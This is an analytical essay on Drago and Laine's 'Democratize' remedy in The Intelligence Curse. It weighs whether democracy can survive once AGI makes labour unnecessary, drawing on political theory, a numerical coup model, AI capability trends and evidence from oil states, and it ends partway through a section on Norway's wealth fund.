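# "Democratize": the proposal in The Intelligence Curse to strengthen democratic institutions against AGI

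## What Drago and Laine propose and why

"Democratize" is a proposal to tie governments more closely to their citizens before artificial general intelligence (AGI) makes those citizens' labour unnecessary. AGI here means AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine published the proposal in April 2025 as the last of three remedies in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays on what happens to ordinary people when the powerful no longer need them. The proposal consists of a list of AI tools and a list of political reforms.

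Drago studied history and politics at Oxford and managed local election campaigns in North Carolina before moving into AI governance, according to a biography at MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. Laine came from AI safety research. They later founded Workshop Labs, which set out to build "user-aligned" AI models, fitted in detail to one person's goals and judgement. The company has since joined the AI company Thinking Machines, where both now work. They have therefore had a commercial interest in one of the technologies they recommend, as Drago has said in interviews.

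### Why people would lose their leverage

Drago and Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten those in power by voting or revolting. A government that lives on taxes earns more when its citizens earn more, so it builds schools and roads, runs reliable courts and protects free speech. It also needs citizens to fill its army. In a later chapter, they write that leaders "cannot have an economy or a military without the people". All this gives citizens the bargaining power to win concessions that their rulers would rather not make. Employees have bargaining power too. Silicon Valley firms do their engineers' laundry because the engineers could leave, even though the firms don't expect the laundry itself to make money.

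AGI would remove the state's need for its people's work. If software and robots do that work more cheaply, a state can get its income from the companies that own them, and it no longer earns back what it spends on schools. Drago and Laine compare this to a rentier state, which gets most of its income from a resource such as oil rather than from taxing its people's work. They took the name of their series from the "resource curse", the disputed tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have worse government and poorer citizens than their wealth would suggest. They expect AI to be worse than oil. Oil runs out, which gives its owners some reason to develop other industries, and an oil state still needs people to manage the income and staff the army. AI keeps improving and could eventually do those jobs too.

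Some economists and others reply that people will always want humans to do certain jobs, such as teaching. Drago and Laine agree that parents will want human teachers, but they argue that nobody with money will have a reason to fund the schools.

Drago and Laine also don't expect revolt to make up for the lost leverage. Some oil-rich autocrats built welfare states because they feared an uprising, but AI would add to what the sociologist Michael Mann called infrastructural power, a state's capacity to reach into society and carry out its decisions. A government with enough of it could spot nearly every serious threat early, and cheap autonomous drones could defeat an armed crowd. Drago and Laine conclude that autocracies with labour-replacing AI will succumb to the curse, and that democracy is probably a precondition for escaping it. Their proposal therefore relies heavily on the vote, and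 the main objection is that the vote may not be enough once labour has lost its value.

Drago and Laine do not treat any of this as certain, since cultures and institutions have inertia, but they think incentives prevail in the long run. One of their examples comes from work by MacInnes and colleagues on the ancient world. Bronze made excellent weapons but was scarce, so a small chariot-riding elite could arm itself and dominate everyone else. Ironworking later let states equip whole armies of infantry, and both power and wealth spread out. The example also shows why Drago and Laine write so much about technology. If tools can either concentrate or disperse power, it matters which ones people choose to build.

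### Three remedies that lean on one another

The Intelligence Curse presents its remedies in the order Avert, Diffuse, Democratize, but Drago and Laine arrived at them in the opposite order, as they explained on the Limitless Podcast soon after publication. They began with Norway, where good institutions let voters share out the oil money. Then they noticed that people tend to have political power when they have economic power, so a democracy whose citizens had no economic power would be fragile. This led them to Diffuse, which means spreading AI widely so that people stay economically relevant. But widely available AI could help someone build a bioweapon or attack a power grid, and fear of such an event would give governments a strong reason to take control of the technology. They therefore added Avert, which means preventing AI catastrophes without centralizing control.

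Drago and Laine base this chain on a concession early in the chapter on remedies: "institutional solutions alone won't be stable". The curse may take effect before reforms are finished, through anything from a slow fall in labour's share of income to a coup. Reforms that do pass would have to survive for decades against the interests of the people in charge of them.

The measures Drago and Laine list under Avert include screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring wastewater for pathogens, using AI to verify and rewrite insecure code, and researching how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. They want governments to fund this work on the model of Operation Warp Speed, the American crash programme for Covid-19 vaccines. Diffuse starts with cheap and open models and tools that keep a person in charge of the work. Later, user-aligned models would act in the economy on their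 owners' behalf and earn them an income. Drago and Laine would also ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards.

Drago and Laine acknowledge that Diffuse will only work for a limited time. Human augmentation is not "an infinitely durable fix", and they expect that fewer and fewer people will be able to compete with AI. They hope that by the time few people can, a great many will own pieces of the AI economy, so that ownership can do some of what labour does now.

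The time that would take is a weak point in the proposal. In April 2025, Drago and Laine extrapolated from measurements by the evaluator METR and estimated that AI would not be able to complete month-long software tasks with 80% reliability for almost seven years. They added that algorithmic breakthroughs would very likely shorten this, but that AI should take longer to master vague, context-dependent tasks than the well-defined software tasks METR measured. They concluded only that people had "at least a few years", which is not long for much of the public to acquire a stake in the AI economy.

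Drago and Laine give three reasons to strengthen institutions even though institutions cannot hold on their own. First, the curse weakens the incentive of governments and companies to care about people, and Drago and Laine expect diffusion to restore much of that incentive, but not all of it. Second, AI makes top-down control easier by automating decisions, surveillance and enforcement, and more powerful institutions need more careful design. Third, keeping people economically relevant will take legislation that moves the benefits of AI towards them, which a corrupt or gridlocked state cannot pass. They write that a stable and effective democracy "can override capital incentives and niche interest groups".

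This last argument complicates the order of the remedies, because democracy needs diffusion to last but must already be working to legislate for it. A country that starts with sound institutions and a broad economy might keep both, but one with weak institutions may get neither. Drago and Laine seem to accept this, since they predict that weak democracies "will crumble under the weight of AGI".

### The tools

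Drago and Laine sort their democratizing technologies under four headings and give most of them only a few lines.

Representation covers ways to tell policymakers what people want in more detail than a poll can. One is the digital advocate, an AI model that represents the views of a person or group to policymakers. Drago and Laine credit this idea to Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues. A user-aligned model could do this job. Another is software that gathers and organizes written or spoken opinions from large numbers of people, such as Talk to the City, a project of the AI Objectives Institute. Drago and Laine imagine a politician who can ask an AI any question and learn as much as if Tocqueville had spent a year travelling among the voters.

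Verification and trust is the longest list, and its tools would let people check a claim or a decision without having to trust whoever stands behind it:

- proof that an account belongs to a human being, for instance through anonymized biometric tokens like those of World Network (formerly Worldcoin)
- AI auditors that examine confidential records and report only whether somebody has kept to the rules, with uses up to and including arms control
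- AI advisers with no career or party of their own to protect
- AI trackers of government activity, which could show which companies lobbied for a bill and what changes they probably wanted

Coordination means making agreements easier to reach and keep. AI could negotiate contracts among parties who would otherwise find the process too slow or expensive. It could also enforce some contracts automatically, for example by paying a contractor once the work is satisfactorily delivered.

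To improve the information environment, Drago and Laine want tools that help people find out what is true without being manipulated. They suggest fact-checking modeled on Community Notes, the system on X in which users write and rate corrections to posts. They also suggest "internet gloves", AI that fetches what a user wants from a platform without the addictive parts.

Most of these tools supply information or make deals easier to reach. A digital advocate can tell a legislator exactly what voters want, but the legislator can still ignore them. Such tools fit poorly with the argument that rulers neglect people because they lack incentive, not knowledge. The lobbying tracker suits the problem better because it gives citizens something to use against an official at the next election.

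### The policies

Drago and Laine give the political reforms less space than the tools. In a line each, they call for immediate action to pass campaign finance reform, reform anti-corruption laws, and make the bureaucracy more competent and less bloated. On the podcast, one of them called these the more boring reforms that "you hear all the time". The case for them is that if politicians' self-interest is about to conflict more with the public's interests, money should not be allowed to strengthen it.

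Drago and Laine also want courts and legislatures to work faster, so that they can keep up with an executive that uses AI. Courts restrain the executive by ruling on its actions, and legislatures by passing laws that bind it, but both take months or years. An executive equipped with AI could act so quickly that each ruling or law would arrive too late, making the executive in effect "the sole and unchecked arbiter" without any change in the law. Drago and Laine do not explain how a court could speed up without cutting the hearings and appeals that make its judgment worth having. The obvious way is to use AI, but Drago has himself pointed out that if every judge relied on the same model, they would all be exposed to its flaws.

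The remaining proposals prepare for a world in which many people produce little of economic value. A sovereign wealth fund, or state-owned investment fund, could hold public stakes in highly automated companies and pay a fixed percentage directly to citizens. A constitution could require the government to meet basic needs. Drago and Laine expect the money to keep consumer businesses alive and let people start ventures of their own. They want governments to prepare these measures now and introduce them if needed. This timing is risky on their own account of incentives, because citizens will have lost much of their leverage to demand the measures by the time the need is clear. Elsewhere in the series, they also warn that a state which taxes its AI companies to pay a basic income could fall behind states that do not, and they do not explain why a wealth fund would escape the same pressure.

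Drago and Laine address these proposals to "policymakers" and "governments", and name no country, party or body that would enact them. This omission matters more than it would in most policy papers, because the reforms need the votes of politicians who won office under the existing rules, and the theory predicts that those politicians will have less and less reason to support them. Drago and Laine also don't put the reforms in order, so a reader cannot tell whether cleaner campaign finance has to come before a wealth fund that AI companies would presumably lobby against. Timing is especially important because they do not expect institutions or coordination technology to be ready before the curse begins to take effect.

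Drago and Laine set no measure of success for the proposal. They do offer a sign that the curse is advancing. They note that corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average revenue of OECD countries in 2022, and warn that a government whose revenue came to resemble an oil state's would be in trouble. Tracking revenue this way could help a government understand its economy, but it would not show whether a legislature has become more answerable to its voters.

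### What the authors have said since

Drago and Laine have qualified the proposal but not rewritten it. On the Limitless Podcast, they described their approach to Democratize as "very tech-centric" and said they had not tried to solve everything in politics in one essay. They also recommended electing leaders of integrity, since some of the important decisions ahead may have to go against the incentives.

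In a September 2025 interview for the Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse*, Drago was more pessimistic. He said that full automation would demand stronger institutions than oil did, and that he did not think the United States had them. According to the transcript in The Cognitive Revolution's *Confronting the Intelligence Curse*, he also described technology that strengthens democracy as a source of "fallback options" in case nobody can prevent a monopoly on AI. This is hard to reconcile with the original argument. In the essays, democratic reform is unstable unless AI spreads widely, and under a monopoly it has not spread.

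Drago and Laine's position has changed most clearly on money. In a 2026 advertisement for research fellows, MATS's *Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine*, they say they are "quite skeptical of pure cash transfers" as a long-term answer, because governments grant them conditionally and would have no incentive to continue them. The same doubt applies to a wealth fund that pays out a set share each year, unless something stops a later government from changing the share. They would now prefer schemes that preserve bargaining power, and mention dividends tied to the location of data centres and a universal allowance of computing power. They also ask fellows to look for political indicators that would show automation reducing democratic power, which the essays lacked, and to find out whether any redistribution scheme can last once human labour no longer underpins the social contract.

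## Can democracy last when rulers no longer need workers?

Drago and Laine want the vote to protect people once their labour no longer does, but the vote may itself depend on labour. In an early version of the argument, published on the forum LessWrong in January 2025, Drago wrote that people in healthy democracies could "vote their way out". The first commenter disagreed, arguing that democracy depends on "the economic and military relevance of masses of people" and that without that relevance some other system will become the stable one. If so, Democratize is circular, because it relies on democracy to save people from a change that would already have undermined it. Drago and Laine partly concede the point when they say that institutional reform alone is unstable.

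Ben Garfinkel had reached a similar view years earlier in his essay "Is Democracy a Fad?". Dictatorship was the usual form of government for about five thousand years, and democracy became common only in the last two hundred. To explain the change, Garfinkel draws on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that elites accept democracy when resisting it would leave them worse off. Landowners had a lot to fear from voters, who could divide up the land. Factories were harder to divide, and their owners could threaten to build the next one abroad. Factory owners also gained from schools, and they had more to fear from revolts in crowded cities and conscript armies.

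Garfinkel expects full automation to undo most of this, because strikes, draft resistance and protests would lose their force. Elites would also have more to lose from elections, since a large class living on welfare would have good reason to vote for bigger payments. Garfinkel thinks democracy probably won't last in the long run, but warns that such theories are very hard to confirm and that many historical cases don't fit.

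### Which supports AI would weaken

Garfinkel relied mainly on one theory. *Tearing at the Seams* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews research from political science, economics, international relations and security studies, and sorts the explanations into causes of democracy's rise and causes of its survival.

On this account, democracy rose partly because economic growth narrowed the gap between rich and poor, so the rich feared redistribution less. Rulers needed mass armies and gave people political rights in return for service; European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars. Employers also came to depend on educated workers. Once established, democracies lasted because they did well economically, won more of their wars, and processed information better than centralized regimes such as the Soviet Union.

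Von Knebel concludes that AI threatens all six supports. The greatest danger comes from the automation of labour and rising inequality, and automated armies and easier repression add to it. Of the advantages that helped democracies survive, better information processing seems the most likely to disappear, because AI could let a central government handle the large amounts of data that Soviet planners could not.

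The evidence behind the six is uneven. Some studies find that democracies innovate more, and others find no link. Countries with heavily armed citizens are no more likely to be democratic, which leads von Knebel to doubt that fear of revolt was the main cause of democracy's rise. If revolt never mattered much, losing the ability to revolt matters less than Drago and Laine suppose. But gun ownership is a crude measure of that ability. Employers' need for educated workers probably wasn't the only reason schools were built. The benefits of schooling take decades to appear and are spread across all employers, so no single factory owner had much reason to support it.

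The review also emphasises bargains among the powerful because its cases are mostly transitions that rulers began or assisted. It largely sets aside other influences, such as a country's past experience of political pluralism or its democratic neighbours, which might sustain an old democracy when its elites no longer gain from it. The review therefore makes a good case that AI would remove several supports of democracy, but it doesn't show how much support would remain.

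### The case that voters would keep control

A commenter on another LessWrong post, "The benevolence of the butcher", took the opposite view. The post discussed whether people without economic value would have to live on the goodwill of those who own the machines. The commenter replied that goodwill has little to do with it, because states collect taxes by force and voters in a democracy formally control the state. Capitalists also depend on formal rights, since they hold legal title to their factories and expect the police to enforce it. The commenter doubted that American democracy survives mainly because labour earns about 60% of national income, and thought AI might even strengthen formal authority, since machines that reliably follow orders leave officials less room to ignore the law.

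Another participant answered that people respect these formal rights because, at present, everyone needs everyone else. Institutions might outlive that need through inertia, but probably not for long. I think the comparison between a vote and a property title is good but limited, because someone who owns a robot workforce can use the robots to defend the title, while a voter would have only the vote.

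The political scientist Carles Boix gives a more developed defence of the view that democracy can last. *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy* (Boix, 2021) argues that democracy survives when people who lose elections would still rather accept the result than bear the losses involved in imposing a dictatorship. AI could upset that balance, but elections help to restore it. Politicians who fear losing office respond to whatever is hurting voters, for instance by retraining workers or even blocking a technology. If the response succeeds, it reduces the strain on democracy. This process, which Boix calls re-equilibration, works only if the shock is not too large or sudden and politicians answer to the public rather than to a few rich interests.

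Growth should also help. An extra dollar means less to a rich person than to a poor one, so elites mind taxes less as they get richer. Boix counts 69 democratic breakdowns between 1800 and 2007, none of them in a country with income per head above $10,000. But every democracy above that income needed its workers, so we can't infer from this record that wealth would protect a democracy that didn't. Von Knebel also cites Boese and colleagues, who found that development makes a slide towards autocracy less likely to start but gives no protection once it has started.

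Boix considered two futures. In the first, which seemed more probable in 2021, AI replaces everyone except very highly skilled workers. In the second, full automation, it replaces them too, and the owners of capital receive all the income from production. Average income in rich countries would still rise, but if capital stayed expensive, inequality would become extreme. Boix thinks a full democratic crisis in rich countries is unlikely, but this judgement fits the first future better, because full automation would be a much bigger shock and leave fewer people with any economic power.

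Democracy has worse prospects in poorer countries in either future. Companies that went there for cheap labour could bring production home to robot factories, and industrializing countries would then lose their export markets and part of their middle class. With less money and weaker administrations, their governments would find it harder to respond, and Boix expects their democracies to become more fragile. Existing dictatorships would be less likely to democratize.

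Boix and von Knebel differ over whether AI wealth can move. Boix expects its owners to tolerate democracy because digital know-how can go anywhere, which limits what any one government can take. Von Knebel worries that computing power and data will behave more like oil, which stays where it is and gives elites a reason to control the state. Data centres are much harder to move than software, so each may be right about part of the industry. But if owners tolerate elections because voters can't tax them, people without jobs may keep the vote and still have nothing to live on.

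### An illustration with numbers

Some invented numbers show how these arguments interact. Suppose that elites value income logarithmically, so that losing a tenth of it hurts equally at any level of income. They have an income of 50, and under democracy they pay 10 in transfers to everyone else, a loss of ln(50/40), or 0.223. They could stop paying by seizing power. While the economy depends on labour, strikes and disobedience would make a seizure cost 15, a loss of ln(50/35), or 0.357, so they are better off paying the transfers. Once machines do the work, a seizure costs only 2, a loss of ln(50/48), or 0.041, so they are better off seizing power, and democracy fails.

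| Situation | Loss from transfers | Loss from seizing power | Democracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income 50, transfers 10, seizure costs 15 | 0.223 | 0.357 | holds |
| Income 50, transfers 10, seizure costs 2 | 0.223 | 0.041 | fails |
| Income 500, transfers 10, seizure costs 20 | 0.020 | 0.041 | holds |
| Income 500, transfers 100, seizure costs 20 | 0.223 | 0.041 | fails |
| Income 50, transfers 10, seizure costs 2 and has a 30% chance of failing | 0.223 | 0.249 | holds |

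The third row shows Boix's argument about growth, in which elites ten times richer hardly notice a transfer of 10. But this result depends on the cost of a seizure growing with their income, from 2 to 20. If it had stayed at 2, the loss from a seizure would be only 0.004, and democracy would fail however rich the elites became, because wealth makes the loss from a coup matter less to them, just as it does with taxes. Growth protects democracy only if a failed or costly seizure threatens elites with something that money doesn't make trivial, such as prison.

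Transfers probably wouldn't stay at 10 either. People with no wages would have good reason to ask for a fixed share of a growing economy, and if that share is 20%, growth makes no difference.

In the last row, the elites pay 2 whatever happens, and a failed attempt also costs them half of what they have left. A 30% chance of failure adds 0.3 × ln 2, or 0.208, to the loss. That is enough to save democracy without making labour valuable again. The margin is narrow, since the elites would make the attempt if the chance of failure were below about 26%.

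So institutions can still matter after labour has lost its value, if they make seizing power risky. This partly answers the charge of circularity, because a constitution can protect democracy even from elites who don't want it, as long as it makes them doubt that an attempt to end it would succeed.

### Where the risk would come from

At present a coup can fail because soldiers refuse orders or someone leaks the plan. One participant in the LessWrong debate said that "an AI army doesn't snitch", and imagined an American president who loses an election, alleges fraud and wins the civil war that follows, because an earlier administration had automated much of the military without thinking hard about safeguards. Another commenter, who trusted in formal power, agreed that AI makes it easier to build an army that answers to one person, but said it also makes it easier to build one that obeys the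 law.

Which of these armies a country gets will depend on the decisions it makes when it buys the systems. Of the tools that Drago and Laine propose, AI auditors seem the most useful here, because they could check whose orders a military system accepts and keep its other details secret. A digital advocate would help much less, because it might tell a general that the public opposes a coup, but the general would presumably know that already.

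In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the economist Roger Myerson warns that AI could concentrate power in large organizations and undermine political institutions unless countries reinforce their local foundations. He divides jobs by what people did during the pandemic. "Networkers" could work from home by handling information, while "caretakers" had to go out and look after things in person. Nineteenth-century machines replaced muscle, but the telegraph and its successors created work for networkers, and the educated middle class that resulted may have helped democracy to spread. AI can replace networkers, so large organizations could grow larger with fewer people running them.

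Myerson explains why local foundations matter in *How to Defend Democracy in America* (2026), which is not about AI. Members of Congress have influence over the executive because voters chose them. If a president abolished competitive elections, officials would have little reason to defer to Congress, so its members have a selfish motive to defend elections. State and local governments also give people who lose nationally a stake in the system, because their party may still govern where they live. Both protections weaken when a party abandons whole regions. Twelve states have no Democrat in the current Congress, and eight others have no Republican. Myerson argues that voters who hear from only one party may not mind if its leader eliminates the other.

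Elected governors and mayors make a seizure of power more likely to fail, because an aspiring dictator has to defeat or win over many people who hold office independently. They are a useful addition to Drago and Laine's reforms, which mostly concern national government. But this protection will weaken if local jobs disappear and towns come to depend on money from the capital, because their elected officials, like the citizens of a rentier state, will then have little to withhold.

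### Coups or lost wages

When Drago and Laine published the full essays, one LessWrong reader objected that they had the priorities wrong. The reader argued that economic effects are weak and slow, and that if people lose control of their societies to other people, the cause is more likely to be an AI-enabled coup, propaganda or lobbying. The reader added that preventing these might require quite different policies.

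Laine replied that coups and lobbying both get much easier as people's economic role shrinks, so preserving that role is part of preventing them. Laine granted that economic incentives often work slowly, by letting some states and firms outcompete others, but said that AI could bring a great deal of change in a few years. The reader answered that fast progress would help people plotting coups at least as much. Laine also conceded that the essays say little about propaganda.

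The numbers above partly support both sides. The loss of bargaining power cuts the cost of a seizure from 15 to 2, so Laine is right that the two dangers are connected. But in the last row, democracy survives even though nobody gets their job back. That makes controlling armed force more urgent than any plan to keep people employed, and a government could start on it before knowing how to solve the harder economic problem.

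Laine's point about lobbying is stronger. Soldiers, judges and governors can see a coup and resist it, but elites who can persuade a legislature to cut the transfers lawfully don't need one, and no safeguard on military AI would stop them. Boix's re-equilibration also fails in this case, because it depends on politicians who have not already been bought.

### Competition and time

Drago and Laine give two further reasons to doubt that institutions can be relied on. The first is competition between countries. In a model they borrow from MacInnes and colleagues, a society survives only if it can compete with its rivals. A new technology may make kinder societies possible and still leave people worse off, if the most competitive society it allows is a harsh one. Until now, competition has mostly favoured states that treat people well. If AI does the work, a state that spends money on its citizens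 could fall behind a rival that spends it on computing power and weapons.

This matters more when the burden is larger. In the third row of the table, transfers take 2% of elite income, which a country could probably bear without falling behind. At 20%, the risk of falling behind would be greater. Drago and Laine don't think abundance would solve the problem, because "neither competitive pressures nor human greed have any intrinsic stopping point". They think better coordination might solve it, if new institutions let countries agree not to race each other to the bottom. Their second doubt is whether this coordination would arrive before labour-replacing AI.

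The time available to strengthen democratic institutions looks shorter than it did when *The Intelligence Curse* was written. It estimated that AI would be able to complete month-long software tasks with 80% reliability in early 2032, but there was already evidence for an earlier date. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) made forecasts for 50% reliability, an easier standard, and its date for month-long tasks was about two and a half years earlier when the trend was fitted only to data from 2024 and 2025.

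In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours with 50% reliability. This length was doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with the seven months cited in the essays. A working month is about 167 hours, so if the trend continues, models should reach month-long tasks at 50% reliability around September 2027. Reaching the 80% standard would take longer, but even if models can manage only tasks one-fifteenth as long at that standard, the same doubling rate would get them to a month by about November 2028, more than three years ahead of the essays' estimate.

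These dates are rough. Cotra (2026) says in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that such measurements have become noisy. METR put the 50% figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a range from 5.3 to 66. Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the best models would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought this much too low. The November figure was close to the January prediction, although METR had by then moved to harder tasks.

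Software tasks with checkable answers are also only a small part of the economy, and employers may take years to reorganize around systems that can already do the job. Still, if the trend holds, the American Congress elected in November 2026 will be in office when AI passes the mark that Drago and Laine expected in 2032.

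## Evidence from oil states and from money in politics

No state is yet funded mainly by the work of AI, so Drago and Laine rely mostly on evidence from rentier states funded by oil. These states are the closest known precedent for a government funded by AI companies, and comparing them may help explain what protects people when their rulers don't need their work.

### Oil and democracy

The essays cite *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* by Masi and Ricciuti (2019) on the political effects of oil. In Drago and Laine's summary, most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but states that were already fairly democratic did not. But the study covers only 12 developing countries, so it does not include Norway. It also dates the shock from the year oil discoveries peaked, which can be long after the first discovery.

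Masi and Ricciuti compared each country with a weighted average of countries that had no such peak, choosing the weights so that the average matched the oil country over the preceding decade. They then measured how far the two diverged. To check whether chance could explain a gap, they repeated the exercise on each comparison country as if it had reached a peak in the same year.

The democracy scores range from −10 for a hereditary monarchy to +10 for a consolidated democracy. The table lists the six countries with a lasting and statistically significant shortfall, followed by the two that were highly democratic before the peak.

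| Country | Average in the decade before the peak | About 25 years after | Comparison blend, about 25 years after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cameroon | −7.5 | −4.0 | 5.1 |
| Chad | −8.6 | −2.0 | 1.7 |
| Republic of Congo | −7.5 | −4.0 | 3.8 |
| Sudan | −6.5 | −6.3 | 4.3 |
| Viet Nam | −7.4 | −7.0 | 5.7 |
| Kazakhstan (about 15 years after) | −3.6 | −6.0 | −3.0 |
| India | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.7 |
| Colombia | 8.1 | 7.0 | 9.3 |

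Of the six, only Kazakhstan actually became less democratic. The other five scored slightly higher than before the peak, but the countries in their blends democratized much further in the meantime. This is evidence that oil helps dictatorships survive. It says little about whether a new source of income can bring down an established democracy, which is what Drago and Laine fear from AI. (Of the remaining four countries, Brazil fell behind for about ten years and then caught up, Mexico and Tunisia followed no clear pattern, and Gabon became more democratic after protests forced reforms.)

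The finding that strong democracies escape rests on India and Colombia alone. Both scored below their blends, though not by enough to rule out chance. The blends are also odd, since Spain makes up 88% of Colombia's and Japan just over half of India's. Masi and Ricciuti do cite broader support from Kevin Tsui, who found that larger oil discoveries slow transitions to democracy but have no such effect in countries that are already democratic.

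Masi and Ricciuti suspect that rulers become more repressive when they expect to find less new oil. *Declining oil production leads more democratic governments* makes this doubtful. It follows 36 countries around the year when their oil production, rather than discovery, peaked. Fifteen years later, their democracy scores were about nine percentage points above trend. If scarcity made rulers more repressive, falling production should have lowered those scores. The result fits Drago and Laine's argument better, because a government that loses its oil income needs its citizens' taxes again. But it is discouraging for a world with AGI, because AI would not run out as oil does.

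### Norway

Norway is Drago and Laine's main example of a country that escaped the resource curse. They say it did so "through excellent governance alone", but they also quote a warning from Steinar Holden, an economist who has advised the Norwegian finance ministry. In *Avoiding the resource curse the case Norway* (2013), Holden says it is hard to judge whether other countries could copy Norway. When Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with little corruption, a capable bureaucracy, working courts and a press that watched all of them.

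This is encouraging for countries that already have such institutions and discouraging for the rest, which would have to build them within the few years that Drago and Laine think are left. Even for the first group, Norway is a limited precedent, because its government never stopped needing its people to work. Drago and Laine say oil supplies about 30% of the state's revenue, and most of the rest depends on Norwegians having jobs and spending their wages. Norway's experience is evidence that good institutions can handle a windfall while people still work, but not that they would hold if nobody did.

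*Avoiding the resource curse?*, a history of the country's resource policy since 1900, is also unsure that Norway's escape is complete, because the economy still depends on petroleum.

### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Autocracies with oil differ widely in how they treat people. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both were very poor around 1970, each then had one ruler for decades, and each earned just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand live births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the money.

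Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to rulers' fear of rebellion. Sultan Said, who ruled Oman when oil income began, spent 75% of the 1968 budget on defence and 0.8% on education. He told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people". By then a regional rebellion had become a Marxist movement that aimed to take over the country, and its main grievance was poverty amid oil wealth. In 1970, the sultan's son Qaboos deposed him with British backing and began building schools and clinics within days. Oman had 3 schools that year and 68 in 1973. The army also kept growing, and by 1976 it had defeated the rebels.

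Eibl and Hertog then tested the idea on a worldwide sample, again using weighted comparison groups. In oil-rich countries where a mass movement threatened to seize the central government, secondary school enrolment rose 15 percentage points more than in the comparison group over the next 15 years. Access to health care and education also became more equal. They found no consistent improvement where the rebels only wanted to secede, or where the state had no oil money. The enrolment result comes from just nine countries. The pattern held for left-wing movements but not for religious or fascist ones.

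Rulers who don't need workers may still look after people they fear. Drago and Laine doubt that such fear would protect people after AGI, partly because of AI surveillance and drones. They add that the incentive to neglect people would remain, and that a regime that made concessions could later return to repression.

In Oman, child mortality kept falling for decades after the rebels had lost, which is evidence against the worry about a return to repression. Eibl and Hertog expect welfare programmes to last once they exist, because cutting them gives the opposition something to rally around. They also explain that rulers don't rely on repression alone because it can fail if the security forces defect. But both protections depend on opposition being dangerous and on soldiers being able to refuse orders. AI could remove both conditions, so the argument that repression could return depends mostly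 on surveillance and drones.

The Omani evidence supports only half of Drago and Laine's conclusion that democracy is probably a precondition for escaping the curse. It suggests that frightened autocrats would become rarer, but it doesn't show whether elected governments would do better once they too had automated their armies.

### Is there a resource curse at all?

When the essays appeared, Simon Lermen objected on LessWrong that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways for a comparison to prove anything about institutions. Drago replied with a passage from the political scientist Terry Karl, who argues that the source of a state's revenue shapes the state itself, so countries that depend on the same export develop similar weaknesses unless they built a strong state beforehand. Drago also cited nineteenth-century Peru, where income from guano, a fertilizer made of bird droppings, let the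 government abolish a tax and put off modernizing its finances.

Karl proposes a mechanism but doesn't answer Lermen's objection about evidence. Norway might have prospered without oil. According to VoxEU's *Norway's wealth not just oil*, Finland and Iceland had about half the income per head of Denmark and Sweden around 1900, and have since caught up without decisive help from natural resources. Comparing Oman with Equatorial Guinea is much better than comparing Norway with Congo, because Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income and neither was democratic.

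Economists often blame the resource curse on Dutch disease, according to *Dutch Disease and the Resource Curse* (2026). Oil exports can push up a country's exchange rate until its other exports become too expensive to sell, while the oil industry draws workers away from factories. If this explanation is right, part of the damage has nothing to do with rulers' incentives and may not carry over to AI. An AI boom could raise the exchange rate, but a technology that replaces workers would be unlikely to cause a labor shortage in other industries.

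Researchers disagree about whether the statistical evidence shows that oil harms democracy in general. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) argued that earlier researchers had mostly compared oil countries with very different countries. When they followed each country over time, in some cases back to the nineteenth century, they found no sign that growing dependence on oil made it more authoritarian. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that looking at such a long period hides a change in oil's effect. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. Governments then nationalized the industry, and from then on oil did hold back transitions to democracy.

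I think Andersen and Ross have the better explanation, because oil can free a government from depending on taxpayers only if the government gets the money. For the same reason, the analogy between oil and AI has a gap. Private companies in a few countries now own the leading AI systems, much as foreign companies once owned the oil. A government elsewhere could lose its income tax revenue as jobs disappear and get little from AI in return. It would then be poor rather than a rentier state, and the record of oil states offers little guidance about that situation.

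The evidence on living standards supports Drago and Laine's argument less than the evidence on democracy does. Smith (2013), in *The Resource Curse Exorcised*, studied major discoveries since 1950 in countries that had not previously been rich in resources. Income per head rose and stayed higher, education improved and infant mortality fell, but democratic institutions got worse. Many studies that find oil states neglecting health and schools compare them with countries of equal income. Eibl and Hertog point out that this is unfair to oil states, since oil itself raised their income. The proper comparison is with the same country without oil, which would usually be poorer. The claim that rulers stop investing in people they don't need is central to the intelligence curse, and on average the oil evidence may not support it.

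No cross-country dataset can settle what AI would do, because every oil state still depends on human soldiers, police and officials, who have families, want wages and sometimes change sides. Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse than oil, but this prediction therefore rests on their argument about automation.

### Who controls a public fund, and who gets paid

Norway's sovereign wealth fund already does half of what Drago and Laine want from such a fund, by giving the public a stake in the leading technology companies. It was worth 22,014 billion kroner on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Norway's Sovereign Wealth Fund Posts Negative 0.5% Q3 Return* (2026). *Norwegens Staatsfonds mit Milliardenverlust* (2026), published by trend, gives the value as about $2.3 trillion. Drago and Laine put it at $1.7 trillion in 2025. Norges Bank Investment Management's *The fund* (2017), a regularly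 updated web page, lists Nvidia as the largest holding, at 612 billion kroner. The twelve largest holdings are all in technology companies, including Microsoft, TSMC and Samsung, and make up about a sixth of the fund.

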